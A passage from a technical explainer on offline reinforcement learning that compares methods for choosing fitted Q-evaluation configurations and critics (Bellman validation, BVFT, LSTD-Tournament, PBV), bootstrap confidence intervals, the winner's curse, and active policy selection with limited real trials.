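On all 25 noisy logs, FQE had a lower value error but a far higher Bellman error. Choosing the method with the lower Bellman error would have picked the wrong one each time.

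This comparison is between critics from different algorithms. When Fujimoto and colleagues compared critics from a single algorithm, on data from the evaluated policy itself, the two errors were strongly correlated, probably because those critics were biased in similar ways. A team tuning FQE also compares critics from a single algorithm, but its log comes from other policies, and this result doesn't show that the correlation holds on such data.

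### Averaging the targets before squaring

The TD error fails because it squares the noise in each target. Several methods average over the noise first.

*Supervised Bellman validation*, from Zitovsky and colleagues, does it with one more regression per critic:

1. Put 80 percent of the episodes in a training set and 20 percent in a validation set.
2. Fit the candidate critics on the training set.
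3. Freeze each critic and fit a separate model that predicts *r* + γ*Q*(*s′*, π(*s′*)) from the state and action, again on the training set.
4. On the validation set, average the squared gap between the critic and that model's prediction, and keep the critic with the smallest average.

The critic in step 3 no longer changes, so its targets are ordinary labels, and a team can choose the regression model by held-out error. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that this choice is itself an unsolved model selection problem. Held-out error finds the best of the candidate models, but if none of them fits the targets well, the misfit affects the estimated Bellman error by an amount that can differ between critics.

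Zitovsky and colleagues designed the method for value-based policies, using FQI's maximum in the target, and used it to choose policies directly. They trained 100 Q-functions on each of 12 Atari logs and averaged the returns of the five that each method ranked highest. A score of 100 percent means the method picked the five best policies, and 0 percent means it picked the five worst.

| Method | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
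|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised Bellman validation | 95% | 81% | 69% | 65% |
| Squared TD error | 87% | 64% | 60% | 47% |
| FQE | 98% | 41% | 53% | 34% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 66% | 37% | 43% | 24% |

FQE ran with a single configuration on one log per game, so its results show how it performs untuned, not the best it can do. The winning method took almost a week per log on six A100 graphics processors. It also needs at least some candidates with a low Bellman error. When only the small networks were available, it chose policies much worse than the best available.

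For policies that do not simply pick the highest-valued action, Zitovsky and colleagues suggest tuning FQE with their method and then using FQE to rank the policies. They leave this to future work, mainly because of the computation it requires.

Miyaguchi's *regret minimisation* applies directly to FQE and needs no extra model. It treats each configuration as a mapping from one function to the next. After each of a configuration's iterations, it fits all the other configurations to the same targets and records how much larger this configuration's held-out loss is than the smallest loss among them. All the configurations have the same noise in their targets, so it cancels in the difference. In the example with good and bad states, no regression can get its squared error at the start below 20.25, and subtracting the smallest loss removes that 20.25. The method adds up the square roots of these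 differences, giving later iterations more weight, and keeps the configuration with the smallest total.

With eight configurations and 20 iterations, this takes up to 8 × 8 × 20 = 1,280 regressions per policy, compared with 160 for running FQE once with each configuration. Miyaguchi also gives a version for long horizons that compares only the final functions. The method compares each configuration with the best one in the set, so if all of them misfit a target in the same way, the difference is zero and the method misses the error.

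*Batch value-function tournament* (BVFT) replaces the regression with grouping. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take two critics at a time and group transitions that have roughly equal values under the first critic and roughly equal values under the second. They then average the targets in each group and measure how far each critic is from these averages. If one of the two critics is the true Q-function, the true values are constant within each group, and only that critic matches the averages exactly. Each critic's score is its worst result over all its pairings.

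BVFT groups transitions by their rounded values, so the width of the rounding is a setting. If the rounding is very fine, each transition is its own group, nothing is averaged, and the score becomes the squared TD error. Very coarse rounding puts unlike transitions in the same group. Zhang and Jiang try a range of widths and keep the one with the lowest loss, which did almost as well as the best width chosen in hindsight. On Atari and four control problems with 50,000 transitions, BVFT nearly always beat the squared TD error.

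BVFT is harder to use with small logs. If each critic takes 50 distinct values, a pair can define up to 2,500 groups, so 3,200 transitions could leave barely more than one per group on average. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) tested BVFT on a log of that size and found that its results mostly matched those of the squared TD error.

### Multiplying instead of squaring

A method can avoid squaring the TD error by multiplying it by a test function of the current state and action, as the mixed one-step and two-step objective described earlier does. The noise then averages out over many transitions. The average product is zero for the true Q-function, whatever the test function, but non-zero for a wrong critic if the test function is large where the critic is wrong. The methods differ in how they obtain the test function.

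Miyaguchi's *kernel loss* multiplies the TD errors of two different transitions, weighted by how similar their states and actions are. Its results depend on which similarity measure the user chooses. On a small inventory-management problem with 480 transitions from a random policy, regret minimisation chose better candidates than the kernel loss under most of the six measures that Miyaguchi tried. The candidates were boosted-tree models that differed only in the number of trees, from 1 to 128. The gap was largest with long episodes and with policies far from the random one.

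*LSTD-Tournament*, from *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, uses the candidate critics as test functions. The score of critic *i* is

$$\max_{k}\Big|\,\text{average of }\;Q_k(s,a)\,\big(Q_i(s,a)-r-\gamma Q_i(s',\pi(s'))\big)\Big|,$$

and the lowest score wins. The name comes from the direct formula for linear models. With *Q_i* and *Q_k* as the only two features, the score measures how badly critic *i* fails that formula's equation. The guarantee therefore requires the corresponding 2 × 2 matrix to have an inverse. Two nearly identical critics make it almost singular, and the bound then becomes very loose. This is awkward for tuning, since neighbouring settings often produce nearly identical critics.

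*Pairwise Bellman validation* (PBV) uses the differences between critics. van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, start from the observation that the ideal test function for critic *i* is its own value error. If critic *j* happens to be the true Q-function, the difference *h* = *Q_i* − *Q_j* is exactly that error. Nobody knows which critic is closest to the truth, so they score critic *i* against every *j* and keep the worst result:

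$$\max_j\Big\{\big|\text{average of }h\,(Q_i-r-\gamma Q_i')\big|-\tfrac14\big|\text{average of }h\,(h-\gamma h')\big|\Big\}$$

A prime marks the value at the next state and the policy's action there. The subtracted term matters when no critic is exactly right. Without it, a very bad critic *j* would make even a good critic *i* look bad by giving a large *h*. The term counters this because it grows faster with the size of *h* than the first term does.

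The table applies these scores to the example with good and bad states, assuming unlimited data and two candidates. Lower is better.

| Score | True Q-function | Critic that outputs 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared TD error | 2.03 | 0.45 |
| Supervised Bellman validation | 0 | 0.45 |
| BVFT (squared gap) | 0 | 0.45 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 0 | 4.5 |
| PBV | 0 | 3.4 |

Only the squared TD error gets it wrong. The problem is easy for the other four because the true Q-function is among the candidates, which is rarely the case in practice.

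### What the guarantees require

All the guarantees assume that the log covers what the policy does. They differ in their other assumptions and in how fast the error falls with the number of transitions, *n*. Halving an error of order *n*^(−1/2) takes four times as much data, and halving one of order *n*^(−1/4) takes 16 times as much.

| Method | Further requirement | Error from limited data | Extra work for *K* critics of one policy |
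|---|---|---|---|
| Regret minimisation | One configuration that fits every possible target well | *n*^(−1/4) | Up to *K*² regressions per iteration |
| Kernel loss | A suitable measure of similarity | *n*^(−1/4) | *n*² products per critic and iteration |
| BVFT | A critic close to the true Q-function | *n*^(−1/4) | About *K*² groupings of the log |
| Supervised Bellman validation | A regression model that fits the targets, and a critic with low Bellman error | Proof only for unlimited data | *K* regressions |
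| LSTD-Tournament | The true Q-function among the critics, and invertible matrices | *n*^(−1/2) | *K*² averages |
| PBV | A coercivity condition | *n*^(−1/2) | *K*(*K* + 1) averages |

Coercivity means that the average of *h*(*h* − γ*h′*) is at least some fraction κ of the average of *h*², where *h* is the difference between any critic and the best one, *h′* is that difference at the next step, and γ is the discount factor. This rules out the cancellation that can give a critic a small Bellman error despite a large value error. When the log comes from the evaluated policy and its states follow their long-run distribution, κ is at least 1 − γ. When the log comes from another policy, the condition can fail, and it can't be checked without knowing the best critic. Even in the first case the guarantee is loose, because the chosen critic's error can exceed the best critic's by 2/κ times the best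 critic's Bellman error, and 2/κ can be 200 when γ is 0.99.

van der Laan and colleagues also give a weighted version, IW-PBV, which uses estimated occupancy ratios to make the log resemble the policy's own visits. This removes the coercivity condition, but the ratios have settings too. They choose among ratio estimates with a tournament of the same kind, this time on the equation that the ratios satisfy.

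### Results on Hopper and Deep OPE

*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* introduced a test on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, that requires no trained critics. Its candidates are a policy's Q-functions under different levels of gravity or noise, computed from simulated episodes. One of the 15 candidates is usually the true Q-function. The test does not use FQE to produce candidates, though it would have been a natural choice, because in preliminary tests it often diverged on policies trained with CQL.

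On logs of 3,200 transitions, LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable of the methods compared. Other methods sometimes beat it but failed badly when the true gravity or noise changed. Choosing was hardest when the candidates differed by a moderate amount, because very similar candidates all give nearly the right value and very different ones are easy to tell apart.

van der Laan and colleagues reran this test and added one on Deep OPE policies. There they trained 60 FQE critics, with different networks, learning rates and training lengths, for each of 220 combinations of robot, log and policy. The table shows the average error of the chosen critic's policy value. Hopper errors are in units of return, and Deep OPE errors are fractions of the gap between the best and the worst policy for the robot.

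| Method | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | Deep OPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| IW-PBV | 2.31 | 5.25 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament, with normalised differences | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.597 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

Every newer method beat the squared TD error in each column. Poor coverage raised every method's error on Hopper by a factor of 1.8 to 3.

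The Deep OPE column matters most for a team tuning FQE because it is the only one whose candidates are FQE critics, and its results are discouraging. The four newer methods are within 0.012 of each other, and all leave an average error of about 60 percent of the distance from the worst policy to the best. Since such different selection rules did about equally well, the quality of the 60 critics is probably what limits accuracy. The test measured accuracy, not ranking, so errors shared by all of a robot's policies would harm a ranking less than these figures suggest.

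Selecting a configuration separately for each policy can make the policies' biases less alike. If policy A gets a large network and policy B a small one, their biases may differ more than if both used the same second-best network. Choosing the highest-scoring configuration for each policy would be even worse, because it favors overestimation.

### Intervals from resampled episodes

Even a well-chosen configuration gives a different score on a different sample of patients. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (Hao, Ji and colleagues, 2021) estimates how different with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that treats the log as if it were the whole population and draws new samples from it. For a log of *K* episodes:

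1. Run FQE on the log to get the score *v̂*.
2. Draw *K* episodes from the log at random, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Run FQE from the beginning on the new sample and record the new score minus *v̂*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 100 times.
5. For a 90 percent interval, find the 5th and 95th percentiles of the recorded differences and subtract each from *v̂*.

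If *v̂* is 0.42 and the percentiles are −0.06 and 0.10, the interval runs from 0.32 to 0.48. The lower end is 0.32 because scores from resampled logs were as much as 0.10 too high, so the original score may also be 0.10 too high.

Step 2 resamples whole episodes because the transitions within an episode depend on each other. A patient who arrives very ill contributes a run of bad transitions, and resampling transitions individually would count them as independent evidence. Hao and colleagues compared both methods with the true distribution of FQE's error in a small grid problem. Resampling episodes reproduced that distribution closely, while resampling transitions gave an irregular, incorrect one.

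The confidence intervals provably approach the right coverage as the log grows, provided the model is linear and satisfies Bellman completeness and the logged features vary in every direction. In tests, the intervals were close to the ideal width and much narrower than those from general probability inequalities. They were too narrow with ten episodes, and the recommendation is to use more than 50. The proof does not cover neural networks, but the method gave sensible confidence regions for them in a sepsis simulator with 100 to 500 episodes.

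#### What the interval leaves out

The interval measures only how much the score would vary from one log to another. In the earlier two-state example, FQE converged to 1.75 for a policy worth 1.1 because the model could not fit every target. Each resampled log would give about 1.75 again, so a large log would produce a narrow interval around the wrong number. Missing coverage has the same effect. If no doctor ever gave a certain drug combination, no resampled log contains it, and every refit has to extrapolate, perhaps in the same way each time.

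The interval also omits uncertainty from the choice of settings, unless the team repeats the selection on every resampled log. That uncertainty may be larger than everything the interval covers, since the bicycle and mobile-health results changed so much with the settings.

#### What it costs

Running 100 resamples takes about 100 times as much computing. For the 96 sepsis policies, that would add 192,000 regressions to the original 1,920. Hao and colleagues reduce the work by first drawing a small subset, for example the square root of the number of episodes, and then drawing the *K* episodes from that subset. With 10,000 episodes, each fit uses only 100 distinct episodes, weighted by how often each was drawn. Their procedure takes two fits per resample, so 100 resamples process about 20,000 distinct episodes, twice as many as one ordinary run. That works for linear models. A large neural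 network may behave differently on 100 episodes than on 10,000, so a team using one would do better to resample from all the episodes and compute intervals only for a shortlist of policies.

### Comparing two policies

Two overlapping intervals do not mean that two policies are indistinguishable. Suppose policy A scores 0.50 and policy B scores 0.44, each with a standard error of 0.05. Their 90 percent intervals are 0.42 to 0.58 and 0.36 to 0.52, which overlap for most of their length. But errors that both scores share cancel in their difference, as in the earlier comparison on shared starting states. The standard error of the difference is

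$$\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B},$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two estimates. With ρ = 0.9, the interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.10, so A is probably better. With ρ = 0, it would include zero.

A team can bootstrap the difference between two policies' estimated values by running FQE for both on the same resampled logs and recording the difference each time. Hao and colleagues prove that the joint distribution of several policies' errors is approximately normal in the linear case. In the sepsis simulator, the correlation between two policies' errors fell as one policy became more random and so less like the other. Comparisons are therefore more precise between similar policies, such as two saved versions from one training run, than between very different ones.

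### Why the winner's interval is too optimistic

An interval that is valid for a policy chosen in advance is not valid for the policy with the highest score. As Ben-Haim's argument showed, that policy is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. Suppose ten policies are equally good and their scores have independent, normal errors. Each policy's 90 percent interval has a 5 percent chance of lying entirely above the true value. For the policy with the highest score, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. With 96 such policies, it is 99 percent.

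Correlated errors reduce the winner's excess, because luck that raises every policy's score does not help any one of them win. If every pair among the ten has a correlation of 0.9, the average excess falls from 1.54 standard errors to 0.49. Resampling the log does not remove the excess, because the interval is still centred on the inflated score. Removing it still requires a further set of records.

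Ranking policies by the lower ends of their intervals can increase regret, as Yang and colleagues found, but it suits a hospital that will replace current practice only if the new policy is very likely to be better. For that purpose, all the bounds must hold at once. With 96 policies and a 5 percent chance of any failure, a simple correction puts each bound about 3.3 standard errors below the score instead of 1.6. The bounds are still too high for policies that rely on rare actions, because the bootstrap captures little of the error from extrapolation. Combining the bounds with a measure of how well the log supports each policy, such as the feature mismatch from the linear theory, would be safer than using either alone.

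### Spending a few real trials

If a team can run some policies for real, the offline scores only have to produce a good shortlist. A smaller shortlist size *k* allows more trial episodes per policy but makes it more likely that the best policy is left out. Suppose the return of one episode has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the team can run 100 trial episodes. Testing 96 policies allows about one episode each, so each average has a standard error of about 0.5. Testing only the top five allows 20 episodes each, which reduces the standard error to 0.11.

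Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Active Offline Policy Selection*, avoid fixing *k* in advance. They choose each trial in the light of all the earlier ones. They treat a policy's FQE score as one noisy measurement of its value and every trial return as another, and weight each by its precision:

$$y_k=\frac{\hat v_k/\sigma_v^2+\sum_i r_{k,i}/\sigma_r^2}{1/\sigma_v^2+N_k/\sigma_r^2}$$

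Here *v̂_k* is the FQE score of policy *k*, *r*_{k,i} are the returns of its *N_k* trial episodes, and σ_v and σ_r are the standard deviations of the noise in the score and in the returns. If the FQE score is 0.6 with σ_v = 0.3, and four trials average 0.2 with σ_r = 0.5, the combined estimate is 0.36.

Trials of one policy also inform the estimates of others. Konyushkova and colleagues compare the actions that two policies choose in a sample of logged states, and assume that policies with similar actions have similar values. They model the policies' values with a Gaussian process, a joint normal distribution, so each trial updates the estimates for similar policies. The number of trials needed then depends more on how varied the candidates are than on how many there are.

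The team next tries the policy with the highest upper confidence bound, which is its estimated value plus a multiple of its uncertainty. With a multiple of 2, a policy at 0.5 ± 0.1 has a bound of 0.7 and one at 0.3 ± 0.3 has a bound of 0.9, so the team tries the second. When the budget runs out, the team chooses the policy with the highest estimated value rather than the highest bound.

The tests used up to 96 policies on each of nine control tasks, up to 256 on four robot-arm tasks and 210 on three Atari games. The method soon had lower regret than choosing by FQE alone or spreading the trials evenly without FQE.

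Its statistical model treats FQE's errors as independent noise of the same size, although FQE can overrate a whole family of policies, as it did with D4PG on the humanoid tasks. The model partly makes up for this by using the similarity between policies. On a humanoid task, policies from the same training algorithm clustered clearly by their actions, so if one policy does worse than expected in a trial, the estimates for its whole cluster fall.

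*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the budget to improve policies as well as test them. For each starting policy, it fits a line to the recent values to forecast the policy's value after another round of training in the real environment. It trains the policy whose forecast has the highest upper bound, tests the result and repeats. To decide how much to explore, it widens the forecast intervals until an upper bound exceeds the best value found so far.

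Both methods deliberately run policies whose value is uncertain. With a laboratory robot, a bad trial wastes time, but in a hospital it could harm patients. A hospital team could therefore limit trials to policies with acceptable lower bounds, then use the upper bounds to choose among them.
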